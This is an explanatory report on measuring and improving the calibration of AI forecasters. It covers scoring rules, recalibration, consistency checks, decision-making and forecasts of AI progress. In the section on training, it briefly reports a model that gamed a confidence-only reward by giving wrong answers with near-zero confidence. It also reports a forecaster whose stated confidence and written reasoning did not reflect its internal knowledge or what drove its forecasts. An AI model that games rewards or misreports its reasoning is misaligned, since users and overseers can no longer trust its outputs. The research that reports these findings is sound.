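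Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so models released since this test may have better coverage. A user would have to check this, for example with the audit of fifty forecasts described earlier.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score can be split into three parts that show why a forecaster did well or badly. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group $k$ has $n_k$ forecasts of probability $p_k$, and the event happened in a share $\bar o_k$ of them. With $N$ forecasts in all and an overall event frequency of $\bar o$,

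$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and it equals the score of someone who gives every event a probability equal to the overall frequency.

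Suppose two models forecast the same ten events. The cautious model gives five events a 40% chance, and two of them happen. It gives the other five a 60% chance, and three happen. The bold model gives five events a 10% chance, and one of them happens. It gives the other five a 90% chance, and four happen.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
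| Bold | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The cautious model is perfectly calibrated but barely better than answering 50% every time. The bold model is much more useful, although it is overconfident, since events it gave a 90% chance happened only 80% of the time. This overconfidence is easy to correct by changing its 10% forecasts to 20% and its 90% forecasts to 80%, which would reduce its score to 0.16. Relabelling can't improve the cautious model, because its two groups of events happened at nearly the same rate.

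In practice, testers group forecasts into bands such as 60% to 70%, which makes the split approximate.

### Calibration on prediction-market questions

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that closed in October and November 2025. The models had no search tool and stated a confidence with each answer. The last three columns show how often answers were wrong when the model's confidence was above a given level.

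| Model | Correct answers | Average confidence | Wrong, above 70% | Wrong, above 80% | Wrong, above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 27.1% | 23.1% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 24.7% | 23.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 25.9% | 29.9% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 30.3% | 28.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 32.3% | 32.6% | 32.4% |

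A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time when its confidence is above 90%. Qwen was wrong about a third of the time at all three thresholds, so a user would learn almost nothing from whether it stated 75% or 95%.

Nel also reports that GPT-5.2, which did the most reasoning, was by far the worst calibrated, but that result is doubtful. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave only one number below 50. Its numbers were probably its confidence in its own answers, in which case the test counted "no, 95% confident" as a 95% forecast of "yes". The table above avoids this problem because it uses confidence in the chosen answer.

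Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction, so its results by probability band are easier to interpret.

| Stated chance of "yes" | Questions | Average stated | Actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

Claude was overconfident at both ends of the scale. With Nel's ten narrower bands, its Brier score of 0.227 breaks down into about 0.020 for reliability, minus 0.034 for resolution, plus 0.241 for uncertainty. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a reliability term of about 0.006 by chance, because each band contains so few questions.

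A larger test found better calibration but no better resolution. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 past Polymarket questions, again without search. About half of the questions had closed after June 2025, and on those Claude Opus had a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215. A reliability of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

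The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only 11% to 15% better than a constant forecast of the overall frequency. Perfect recalibration would have improved Claude Opus's score from 0.193 to about 0.181. Its larger problem was that, without recent news, it couldn't tell which events would happen. Some questions closed before the newer models' training cutoffs, but leaked answers can't explain these results, because Opus 4.1, whose cutoff was in March 2025, had the best score.

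Other tests have found underconfidence. Alur and colleagues report that models often give about 60% to events whose true probability is nearer 85%, and suspect that training on human feedback rewards caution. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that models were typically overconfident about events they considered likely, but fairly well calibrated on events they put below 10%. But when Lu asked for forecasts in the form of a story, two Claude Sonnet models were underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

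The most favourable results come from Prophet Arena, a live benchmark. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports small calibration errors for many models over 1,367 events. But each model received recent news and the latest market prices, and a model can be well calibrated just by repeating well-calibrated prices.

However, market prices aren't always well calibrated. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices for political events on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, so they may need correcting.

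### Recalibration on a track record

Platt scaling corrects stated probabilities using a forecaster's past results. It converts each probability to log-odds, multiplies by a slope $a$, adds a shift $b$ and converts back:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b$$

The user chooses the $a$ and $b$ that would have given the best scores on past forecasts. A slope below 1 corrects overconfidence by moving forecasts towards 50%, and a slope above 1 does the opposite. The shift corrects a tendency to give "yes" too much or too little probability.

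For the bold model above, 90% should become 80%. The odds are 9 to 1 at 90% and 4 to 1 at 80%, so with no shift the slope is ln 4/ln 9 = 0.63. Ten forecasts are far too few for a real correction. The table compares this slope with the fixed value of √3, or 1.73, that Alur and colleagues used to make cautious forecasts bolder.

| Stated probability | Slope 0.63 | Slope 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
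| 70% | 63% | 81% |
| 90% | 80% | 97.8% |
| 95% | 87% | 99.4% |
| 99% | 95% | 99.97% |

The last row shows a danger of steep slopes, since a logarithmic score penalizes a miss at 99.97% far more than a miss at 99%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in a survey of bot makers on Metaculus, a cap on extreme probabilities most clearly distinguished the better bots among the winners.

A correction that helps one system may harm another. Alur and colleagues found that a correction fitted to a different set of past questions improved forecasts only a little over half as much as the fixed slope did. Murphy found no clear gain from correcting a system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though preliminary tests showed a small gain for Kimi K2.5. When Yuan and colleagues applied the slope of √3 to GPT-5.1's forecasts, the Brier score got 1.7% worse. A user should therefore fit the correction to the system's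 own record on similar questions, and refit it when the model or prompt changes.

Intervals can be corrected too. Epstein and colleagues used a conformal method to adjust the models' 99% intervals, which raised coverage from 65% to 99% and improved the Winkler score by 54%. Their questions had fixed answers, so the method may not work as well on future events.

### Averaging repeated answers

A model often gives different probabilities when asked the same question again. Averaging $m$ answers improves the Brier score by exactly the variance of those answers:

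$$(\bar p-o)^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i-o)^2-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

Suppose three runs give 50%, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09, which is better by 0.027. The gain would be the same if the event didn't happen.

Yuan and colleagues averaged ten GPT-5.1 forecasts on each of 1,587 questions, which improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. An improvement of that size implies that the ten answers typically differed from their average by about 10 percentage points. Alur and colleagues found that most of the gain from averaging came from the first five runs.

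Averaging can't remove errors that all the runs share, and it can leave forecasts too cautious. If ten runs each find a different piece of evidence and each give 70%, the combined evidence might justify 90%, but the average is still 70%. This may be why the slope of √3 helped when Alur and colleagues applied it to averages of ten forecasts but hurt when Yuan and colleagues applied it to single forecasts.

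### Training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning can train a model to give better probabilities in the first place. The model reads a question about an event that has already been settled, ideally one after its training cutoff, and writes its reasoning and a probability. A program calculates a reward from the outcome, and training then makes responses with high rewards more likely. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used the negative Brier score as the reward for a model with 14 billion parameters:

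$$R=-(\hat p-y)^2$$

Suppose four responses to one question give probabilities of 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their rewards, which are negative Brier scores, are −0.36, −0.16, −0.09 and −0.01, so training favours the highest probability, whereas it favours the lowest on similar questions where the event doesn't happen. Because the Brier score is proper, these effects balance when the stated probability matches how often such events happen.

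The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a proper score matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. It describes the result as suggestive, because the settled questions may have appeared in the model's earlier training data. It also calls for tests that compare such training with ordinary recalibration, such as Platt scaling, using the same model, data and amount of computing. If Platt scaling achieved the same result, few users would need the training, which takes more computing.

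Designing the reward takes more care when the model chooses both an answer and a confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a small model on factual questions with only the Brier score of its confidence as the reward. The trained model had almost perfect calibration and an accuracy of zero. It had learned to give wrong answers with almost no confidence, which earns nearly the maximum reward. This can't happen in Turtel and colleagues' design, where the question fixes the event and the model supplies only a probability.

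Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid the problem by adding a reward for correctness. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is $c-(q-c)^2$. For an answer with a probability $\pi$ of being correct, the best confidence to state is $\pi$, and the expected reward is then

$$\pi-\pi(1-\pi)=\pi^2$$

The combined reward is highest for the answer most likely to be correct, so choosing a bad answer doesn't increase the model's reward. In the experiment where a different reward produced zero accuracy, the same kind of combined reward gave 63% accuracy on one group of test questions, with an average calibration gap of about 4 percentage points.

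Training that rewards a model only for correct answers can make its calibration worse, because a wrong answer earns the same reward whether the model states 55% confidence or 99%. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model that was overconfident after reinforcement learning in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. The probe was much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, so the model contained information about its own errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect. Customers of the large AI companies can't use such a probe, because they don't have access to the models' internals.

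The written reasoning also did not always show what influenced the forecast. In 23% of the cases where removing a news article strongly affected the forecast, the reasoning did not change to reflect this.

### Consistency checks

All these tests need outcomes, which may take months to arrive. A consistency check compares a model's forecasts with one another, so a user can run it the same day. There are three common checks:

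- The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 100%.
- The probabilities of a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes should also sum to 100%.
- A candidate's chance of winning by at least 5% can't exceed the chance of winning by at least 1%.

If a model gives an event 70% and its negation 50%, at least one of these must be wrong. Someone who treated them as fair prices would pay 70 cents for a contract on the event and 50 cents for one on its negation, then receive exactly one dollar whatever happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by correcting it. For the negation check, the corrected probability comes from averaging two log-odds, those of the event's stated probability $P$ and of the value implied by its negation, $1-N$:

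$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{P}{1-P}+\log\frac{1-N}{N}\right)$$

Here $P$ is 70% and $1-N$ is 50%, which gives about 60%.

Yuan and colleagues found large inconsistencies in GPT-5.1's forecasts, even with web search. The probabilities it gave for an event and its negation typically summed to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. For sets of several outcomes, the typical error was 47 points. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared error by 76% for negations but only 21% for sets of outcomes, so random variation between runs explains most of the first error but not the second.

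They then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on a group of related questions and revise each probability. The table shows how this method and several alternatives compare with GPT-5.1's original forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in errors in sums | Change in errors in ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
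| Trained without a penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes all inconsistencies | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Consistency and accuracy came from different sources. Removing the penalty for inconsistency made the forecasts much less consistent but no less accurate, while removing the reasoning reduced accuracy but not consistency. When told to make its forecasts perfectly consistent, GPT-5.1 did so, but they became less accurate.

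Passing consistency checks is weak evidence of accuracy. A forecaster who gives 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the negation check, and so does one who gives 90% to everything that deserves 10% and 10% to everything that deserves 90%. Failing is more informative because it proves some of the forecasts are wrong, although it doesn't show which ones.

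## From accurate forecasts to good decisions

Probabilities can be consistent, and even accurate on average, but still be wrong in the cases where a decision depends on them. How much this matters depends on what the user can do about the event and the harm each mistake would cause.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a fruit grower can pay 10 to protect a crop for one night, and an unprotected crop loses 100 if there is frost. If the chance of frost is 5%, leaving the crop unprotected costs 5 on average, so protection isn't worth 10. If the chance is 15%, it is. In general, someone with a protection cost $C$ and a loss $L$ that protection would prevent should protect when

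$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

Here the threshold is 10%. If the forecaster says 5% on nights when frost comes 15% of the time, a grower who trusts the forecast leaves the crop unprotected and loses an average of 15 a night, instead of paying 10 to protect it.

An average score can hide this. Suppose that on 900 of 1,000 nights the forecaster forecasts 1% and the actual frequency is 1%. On the other 100, it forecasts 5% and the actual frequency is 15%. The Brier score is 0.0227. Changing the 5% forecasts to 15% would improve the score by only 0.001, but it would cut the grower's costs on those 100 nights from 1,500 to 1,000.

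A larger error can also be harmless. If the forecaster says 60% and the true frequency is 40%, the Brier score worsens by four times as much per night, but the grower protects the crop either way.

The Brier score does have a meaning for decisions, though it describes an average user. Take a loss of 1 and a cost $c$, and compare someone who follows the forecast $p$ with someone who knows the outcome $o$. If there is no frost, the follower wastes $c$ whenever $c$ is below $p$. If there is frost, the follower loses an extra $1-c$ whenever $c$ is above $p$. Averaging over all values of $c$ between 0 and 1 gives

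$$\int_0^p c\,dc=\frac{p^2}{2}\ \text{ if } o=0,\qquad \int_p^1(1-c)\,dc=\frac{(1-p)^2}{2}\ \text{ if } o=1$$

Both are half the Brier score, so the score measures the extra cost to a population of users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The grower has only one threshold, so they should check the forecasts near it. They can apply the earlier test for prediction intervals to 50 past forecasts of a 5% chance of frost, counting each frost as a miss. If the true frequency of frost after such forecasts were 15%, the test would detect the difference about 78% of the time.

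Without such a record, the grower can at least ask how wrong the forecast would have to be to change the decision. Here the true chance would have to be twice the stated one. An error that large is realistic, since in QuantSightBench outcomes fell outside language models' 90% intervals two to four times as often as the 10% those intervals imply.

### M6: forecasts and investments from the same teams

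Most forecasting competitions score only the forecasts, but the sixth M competition also scored the decisions entrants based on them. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a live contest on 50 large American companies' shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, bonds or commodities. The contest began in March 2022, ran for 12 four-week rounds and offered $300,000 in prizes.

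In each round, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100 assets, the next fifth, and so on. The organisers scored these forecasts with the ranked probability score, which the AI Weather Quest also uses. The benchmark forecast gave each fifth a 20% probability. Each team also submitted a portfolio, which could include bets that an asset would fall. Its investment score was its total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns. The benchmark portfolio put equal amounts into all 100 assets.

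Of the 163 teams that entered at the start and so qualified for the overall ranking, 38 (23.3%) beat the forecast benchmark, 47 (28.8%) beat the investment benchmark and 11 (6.7%) beat both. If success at the two tasks were unrelated, we would expect about 6.7% of teams to beat both (23.3% × 28.8%), which matches the actual share. Among the 138 teams that didn't just copy the forecast benchmark, the correlation between forecast accuracy and investment score was 0.04.

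The contest had little chance of showing that accurate forecasts benefit investors, so its failure to do so does not establish that they are useless. This is partly because the differences in accuracy were small. None of the 11 teams that beat both benchmarks improved on the forecast benchmark by more than 2.2%.

Investment scores were also very noisy. If a portfolio had independent daily returns and no expected gain, its score over 240 trading days would have a standard deviation of √240, or about 15.5. The scores of the teams with original portfolios varied less than that, with a standard deviation of 9.8. Sixteen of those teams scored above 6.4, which the organisers call a notable improvement on the benchmark's 0.5, but a portfolio chosen without skill would score that high about a third of the time. Makridakis and colleagues accept that a year is too short to separate skill from luck.

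Many teams don't seem to have used their forecasts either. The 15 best investors put no more money into the assets they had forecast well, and neither did the best 15 among those who had said they would connect their forecasts and investments. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted something new in every round, and 39 never updated their first entry. The forecasts also covered only relative performance, so a team could correctly predict which shares would do best and still lose money when everything fell. The benchmark portfolio lost more than 6% in four of the 12 rounds.

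Makridakis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 among the top 20% of teams in the combined ranking. But it was only 0.12 among the top 5%, and it disappeared when they included more than 40%. They tried these cut-offs after they knew the results, so the 0.7 is weak evidence.

The evidence for overconfidence is stronger. Even the 38 teams that beat the forecast benchmark gave probabilities that were too extreme, and outcomes given more than about a 30% chance happened less often than forecast. The organisers' risk model showed that most teams took much more investment risk than their forecasts justified. Averaging worked well again for forecasts, since the average of all 138 teams' forecasts beat the benchmark. But the average of their portfolios beat the investment benchmark only when the worst fifth of teams was excluded, and nobody could have identified those teams beforehand.

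### How overconfidence can waste a real advantage

Bets on a prediction market connect accuracy and money more directly. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and costs $m$, and a trader believes the probability is $p$, which is higher. The Kelly rule, a standard formula for maximising long-run growth, is to stake a share $(p-m)/(1-m)$ of one's money. The trader's wealth is then multiplied by $p/m$ if the event happens and by $(1-p)/(1-m)$ if it doesn't. If the true probability is $q$, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth is

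$$g=q\ln\frac{p}{m}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-m}$$

This is the trader's expected logarithmic score minus the market's. A trader who follows the rule therefore makes money in the long run only if their forecasts are more accurate than the market's.

In the table, the price is 30 cents and the true probability is 35%. All three traders are right that the contract is underpriced, and each would gain 5 cents on average by buying one. The last column shows what $100 would typically become after 100 such bets, ignoring fees.

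| Trader's forecast | Share of wealth staked | Growth per bet | $100 after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7% | +0.6% | $178 |
| 40% | 14% | +0.05% | $105 |
| 45% | 21% | −1.5% | $23 |

The third trader has found a real opportunity but loses most of the money by betting too much on it. Smaller bets, such as a quarter of the Kelly amount, would turn the same forecasts into a profit. So a buyer of forecasts has to choose how to use them as well as which ones to buy, and the safest choice depends on how overconfident the source tends to be.

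### Live trading tests of AI systems

The live benchmark Prophet Arena also calculates what its models would have earned by betting at market prices. Yang, Mahns and colleagues described these returns as promising, but found that the models took in new information more slowly than the market did as an event approached. Simulated bets probably overstate what a user could earn, because a real purchase can raise the price, and many markets have few sellers.

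Testing models with real money is more realistic but not necessarily more informative. In autumn 2025 a company called Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts for about two weeks. Qwen3 Max gained roughly 22% and GPT-5 lost roughly 60%. This ranking is almost no evidence of which model forecasts better, because each model had only one account and traded with borrowed money for a short time in a volatile market. Prophet Arena is a better guide because it tests models on many separate events.

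Astral Codex Ten reports that a bot from Preseen also beat every human entrant in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament on financial questions. The result is evidence that the bot forecasts well, but entrants didn't have to trade on their forecasts.

### Founders' reported profits

The same blog reports more striking claims from two founders. One said an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The other said their company was beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises, and had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

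These are selected cases, since a founder whose system lost its $35 would have no success to present at a conference. Selection could have a large effect. If 65,536 people each started with $35 and bet everything on 16 fair coin flips in a row, on average one of them would end up with about $2.3 million and the others with nothing.

The Kalshi system probably didn't work like that. Automated systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week, and steady gains over thousands of separate bets would be very hard to explain by luck. The complete list of bets, including those from losing accounts, would settle whether the profits came from luck. The founder said the system had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest. So even if the profits were real, they may be unavailable to anyone who buys the same system today.

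They also don't contradict the finding that no entry on ForecastBench was significantly better than the market price after correction for multiple tests. A benchmark entrant has to answer every question, while a trader can look for the few badly priced contracts and trade only those.

### Zillow's home-buying losses

Zillow, the American property website, used forecasts on a much larger scale. From 2018 it bought homes directly from owners, made repairs and tried to resell them within months. It relied on statistical models to predict resale prices. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter and expected to lose at least another $240 million on them in the next.

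Rich Barton, then the chief executive, said home prices had proved far more unpredictable than the company expected. On this account, the models failed when price growth slowed after being unusually fast in early 2021, a regime change like those that hurt the electricity and epidemic models.

A company that buys homes at a model's valuations can lose money even if the model is accurate on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose the valuations are unbiased, with errors that have a standard deviation of 5% of the home's value. If owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that, the company will overpay by an average of 4% on the homes it buys. Testing the model on all homes would not reveal this, because the errors average out to zero across them. The true effect is smaller than 4%, since real owners know less about their homes' value and some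 will accept a low offer for a quick sale.

Others blamed the managers. Former employees told reporters that Zillow had raised its offers to catch up with Opendoor, a larger rival. Shortages of workers and materials also delayed repairs. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought more than three times as many homes as it sold. The longer Zillow held a home, the further ahead it had needed to forecast the price.

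Opendoor stayed in business in the same market that year, which suggests that prices alone didn't cause Zillow's losses. But Opendoor then lost more than $900 million in one quarter of 2022, after prices had begun to fall, so the business was risky even for the market leader. We would need Zillow's original valuations, its offers and the final sale prices to tell the explanations apart. Zillow's losses show that a business built on forecasts can fail badly, but they are weak evidence that its models were inaccurate by ordinary standards.

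### Conditional forecasts

Tournament questions are usually about whether something will happen. Decision-makers more often want to know what will happen *if* they do something, such as raise a price or close a school. AI companies already sell forecasts of this kind, but prediction markets offer few such questions, partly because they must refund everyone when the condition isn't met.

The evidence on the quality of AI conditional forecasts is thin. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a post on the Astral Codex Ten blog, gives a second-hand account of tests by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement. They thought the systems were still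 worse than top superforecasters but wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better answer within months.

Until then, we shouldn't assume that the near-parity Wilson reports between bots and professionals on ordinary questions also holds for conditional ones. Conditional questions are also slow to test, because they can be scored only if their condition is met. If each condition has a 20% chance of being met, 500 questions will produce only about 100 scores, and the scored questions may not be typical of the rest.

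A user can immediately check whether a system's conditional forecasts are consistent with its overall forecast. The overall probability of an event must lie between its probability if the condition is met and its probability if it isn't. If a system gives a recession a 30% chance overall, 40% if the opposition wins the election and 50% if it loses, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

### Causal forecasts and a strategy game

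Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who has to choose. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the economy is already weak before an election. The opposition has a 70% chance of winning if it is weak and 40% if it isn't. A recession follows 50% of the time from a weak economy and 10% of the time from a strong one, whoever wins. Then

$$P(\text{recession}\mid\text{opposition wins})=\frac{0.4\times0.7\times0.5+0.6\times0.4\times0.1}{0.4\times0.7+0.6\times0.4}=32\%$$

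while the figure if the government wins is 20%. The difference of 12 points is a correct forecast, yet the election result has no effect on the economy at all. Voters who took it as a reason to support the government would be making a mistake.

The remedy is to forecast separately for each state of the economy and then average, using the same weights for both election results:

$$P(\text{recession if we choose }x)=\sum_z P(\text{recession}\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

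Here $x$ is the election result and $z$ is the state of the economy beforehand. This gives 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% for both parties. Ten yes-or-no background variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster to work through, but an AI system could do it with a moderate amount of computation. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works.

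The method depends on choosing the right variables. If the forecaster leaves out an important one, some of the false difference remains. Including a variable that the decision itself changes, such as business investment after the election, removes part of the real effect.

Scoring causal forecasts is difficult because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. To address this, the Forecasting Research Institute uses *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times. If a civilisation survives in 500 of 1,000 replays with an early alliance and 400 of 1,000 without it, the alliance raises its chance of survival by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. Researchers can then compare a system's causal forecast with that figure, and with the system's ordinary and conditional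 forecasts for the same game.

This is a good way to find out whether a system confuses the two kinds of question. A system that confuses them in the game would probably do so elsewhere. Success would be less informative, because a game has fixed rules and a complete record of its current state, whereas a government may not know which background variables matter. Organisations that run randomised trials can do a more realistic test. For example, a company could ask an AI system to predict the results of its next fifty experiments on prices or web pages before running them.

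### Long-range forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 against the outcome soon enough to be useful. Astral Codex Ten describes asking an AI system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated between 5% and 10%.

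The agreement is mildly reassuring because it means the answers don't depend much on which system one uses. But systems built on similar language models and drawing on the same web pages can agree and all be wrong. A user could ask the same systems about intermediate steps, such as whether a particular vaccine will enter a final-stage trial next year. Accurate answers would show that a system can forecast near-term developments in the field, though not that it can forecast 14 years of progress.

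In another case, the two AI systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance to a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, enforced by checks on data centres. The blog's author, whose own movement was funding the idea, decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at. That reaction invites suspicion, and the author admits in the post that it looks bad. Still, a funder needs to know how much a campaign would raise the chance of a treaty, which the forecast doesn't measure. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% could be very valuable if the treaty would prevent a large enough loss, while a treaty with a 60% chance might not need the campaign.

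### Rare events

When the possible loss is very large, the threshold for acting can be far below any probability that tournaments test well. If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 5,000, it is worth buying at any probability above 0.2%. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1% when the true probability is 1%. Someone who trusts the forecast and skips protection loses an average of 50 per case instead of paying 10, but the error worsens the Brier score by only 0.00008, too little for any leaderboard to detect.

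A user's own record won't help much either. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent cases will include no events. A user would need about 1,500 cases with no events to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.2%.

Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare event by dividing it into more common events that they can test. If each of two safety valves fails 3% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail only 0.09% of the time. If one power cut can disable both, the chance that both fail could be close to 3%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether the failures are independent, which can't be confirmed from either valve's record alone.

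### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI combine several of these problems, and their recent record is poor. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. There are seven of these famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved.

The forecast proved wrong within months. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof took 17 million lines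 of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

Alexander reports the 5% without linking to the original question, so its exact wording is unclear. Several other forecasts are easier to trace. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put the question to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters in August and September 2025, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the experts' median for 2040. Metaculus hosts forecasts on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) and its own *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) adds a survey of AI researchers and a personal forecast.

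| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of this kind by about 2054 (median) |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | 2025 | 60% that AI solves one, or substantially helps to, by 2040 |
| Todd | from August 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| 230 Metaculus users | November 2025 | 38% that AI solves the next one |
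| 17 Metaculus users | June 2026 | December 2035 (median), 26.5% before 2030 |

The questions differed. The last one requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge's work with Claude might not count as independent. The case is stronger for OpenAI's 10,000 agents, since the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). As that title suggests, a question about whether a prize is awarded would still be open. Someone who gave 5% to a strictly worded question may therefore have made a smaller mistake than it appears. The panel's wording includes substantial help from AI, so it leaves much less doubt.

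### How much one miss proves

Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives 5% to each of 20 independent events, there is a 64% chance that at least one occurs. If only one does, critics will remember it and forget the other 19.

A single miss is still some evidence. Suppose we had thought there was a 20% chance that these forecasters were badly miscalibrated about AI, so that events they put at 5% really happened 30% of the time. After one such event, the chance that they are miscalibrated rises to

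$$\frac{0.2\times0.30}{0.2\times0.30+0.8\times0.05}=60\%$$

This calculation is fair only if we picked the question before knowing the answer. Alexander picked it as an example of failure, so the update should be smaller. We can avoid this problem by looking at all the forecasts a group made.

Todd compared many forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most of the errors were underestimates. Members of the institute's panel generally expected AI systems to reach a 3-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, meaning that they could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours. AI systems reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. His forecast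 was higher than most, but the actual score was 94% by September. Superforecasters and the general public made the largest underestimates, while AI experts did somewhat better.

This is much stronger evidence than one missed 5%, but weaker than the same number of independent misses would be. Nearly all these results depend on how fast AI models improve, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last. Forecasters who assumed it wouldn't were bound to be too low on mathematics, programming and revenue together, so their misses may be closer to one mistake than to ten. Even so, their probabilities should have allowed for the faster trend continuing, and by summer 2026 they had more than a year of evidence that it had.

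Some forecasts were too high, including *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later revised the figure to about 75%. Most forecasters expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

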